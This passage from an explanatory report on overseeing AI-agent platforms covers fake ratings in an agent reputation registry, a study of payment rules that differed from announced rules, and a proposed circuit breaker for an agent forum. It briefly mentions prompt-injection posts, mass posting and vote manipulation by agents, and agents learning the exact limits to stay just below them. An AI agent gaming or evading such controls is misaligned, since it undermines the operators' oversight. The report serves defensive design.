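| Reviewers flagged as coordinated Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry blocks an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open another account and rate it from there. The median cost of creating or ruining a reputation was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Reviewers also use different scales, and a single extreme rating can change an agent's overall score.

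The flags come from a detection method and don't prove wrongdoing, so some of the flagged reviewers are probably honest. Even so, an agent that trusted the displayed scores on Base would mostly be relying on suspicious accounts. Karma on Moltbook is an unreliable guide too, but other agents may also use this registry's ratings to decide whom to pay.

Most ratings aren't linked to a transaction that anyone can check. Requiring proof of payment with every rating would make fake ratings more expensive, though someone who controls both the rating account and the rated account could pay themselves and lose only the fees. The public ledger let outsiders find the suspicious patterns, but it didn't prevent them.

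### When the announced rules aren't the real ones

Knight's managers wrongly thought all eight servers were running the same code, and a platform's users can be similarly wrong about its rules. AITRAP is a public platform, launched in October 2026, where 22 agents build on each other's reasoning and earn credits. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) compared AITRAP's announced rewards with its payment records.

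On 21 October, the platform announced a tenfold reward of 200 credits for continuing a line of reasoning. The code paid a bonus of 180 credits, and only if the contribution met four anti-abuse conditions. It also appeared to require a second agent to build on the contribution and a third to build on the second's work.

The records support this extra condition. None of the 301 contributions that failed it received the bonus, while 36 of the 53 that met it did. Lei and Lei couldn't explain why the other 17 went unpaid.

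The official rules page was also wrong. Five days after the change, it still listed 10 credits for two types of contribution whose announced values were now 40 and 50. From 28 November, payment records showed a base amount of 100 for every type, which matched neither the page nor the announcement.

The first author, Lei Zhenbing, created the platform, which gave the researchers full access to its data but also an interest in how the results looked. A separate agent did the main check on their work using the same public data, so it wasn't an independent replication. The unexplained payments are notable partly because even researchers with this access could not fully reconstruct the rule.

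Overseers should therefore test whether rules work in practice. If a forum limits accounts to 100 comments a day, the operator could have a test account try to post a 101st, and outsiders could look for accounts that have exceeded the limit.

### Where the comparison with forums breaks down

Trading controls use numbers that are closely tied to the harm. A broker can calculate how large a loss it can afford, and a position above that amount is dangerous whatever the reason for it. Text has no equivalent measure, because one post containing a prompt injection can do more damage than 5,000 silly ones, and counting posts or votes can't distinguish the two cases.

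Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades, as they did after the Flash Crash, and pausing a market stops the harmful trading. On a forum, deleting a harmful post or pausing activity does not undo the post's effect on agents that have already read it.

Markets also have brokers, which must check orders before sending them to an exchange. Brokers that fail to do so answer to a regulator. Most agents have no such intermediary because their owners connect them directly to the forum, so the operator would have to make the checks itself.

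The comparison with markets holds better for floods of duplicate messages. Duplicate orders and duplicate posts are both easy to count without understanding them, and a program sending either can do a lot of damage before a person reads the first alert.

### A possible circuit breaker for a forum

The following design is an inference from trading controls and Moltbook's history. The thresholds are illustrative, and an operator would need to test them on its own past data.

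| Measure | Possible trigger | Automatic response | Moltbook problem it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting rate of one account | More than 10 posts in a minute | Hold the account's further posts | Hackerclaw's 4,999 posts in a minute |
| Duplicate posts | More than 100 near-copies in ten minutes, from any number of accounts | Hold further copies until a person has judged one | Floods of token commands |
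| Vote concentration | More than half of a post's first 50 votes come from accounts with one owner or registration date | Freeze the post's rank | Bought or automated votes |
| Posting rate of the whole site | Five times the four-week average, or above a fixed ceiling | Hold all new posts for ten minutes and alert a person | Surges like the one on 9 February |

The first limit would have held back 4,989 of Hackerclaw's 4,999 posts. The last limit needs a fixed ceiling, just as markets need a fixed reference price, because a flood that grows slowly would also raise the average.

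Duplicates are a poor reason to stop a whole site. Token commands made up more than half of one large collection of Moltbook posts, so a circuit breaker that halted the forum whenever half its posts were copies might have kept it closed for days. Holding only the copies would let other agents continue.

False alarms from the site-wide limit would cause fairly little disruption. If the system checked every ten minutes and wrongly triggered once in 1,000 checks, it would cause about one false alarm a week. At Moltbook's late-February rate, each would delay about 220 posts by ten minutes.

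If each of 1,000 communities had its own breaker, the same error rate would produce 144 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, they would take up 12 hours of staff time. People would probably start ignoring the alarms, as Knight's staff ignored the 97 emails.

Some false alarms would do more harm than a short delay. If agents discovered a security leak, many might post nearly identical warnings at once, and the breaker would hold those too. An attacker could also flood a community to get it halted. Limits on individual accounts are harder to exploit this way, so an operator should try those before pausing a community.

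Participants may also change their behavior when they expect a halt. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after 7 percent. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators suspended it after the second closure. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the market closed. Agents that learned a forum's exact limits could similarly rush to post before a halt, or stay just below the limits.

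An operator also has to decide what happens if no one answers the alert. Releasing everything after ten minutes would let a flood through at night, but holding everything until morning would let one attacker silence the forum for hours. A reasonable compromise would be to release posts from unaffected accounts automatically and hold the suspected copies until a person had looked at one.
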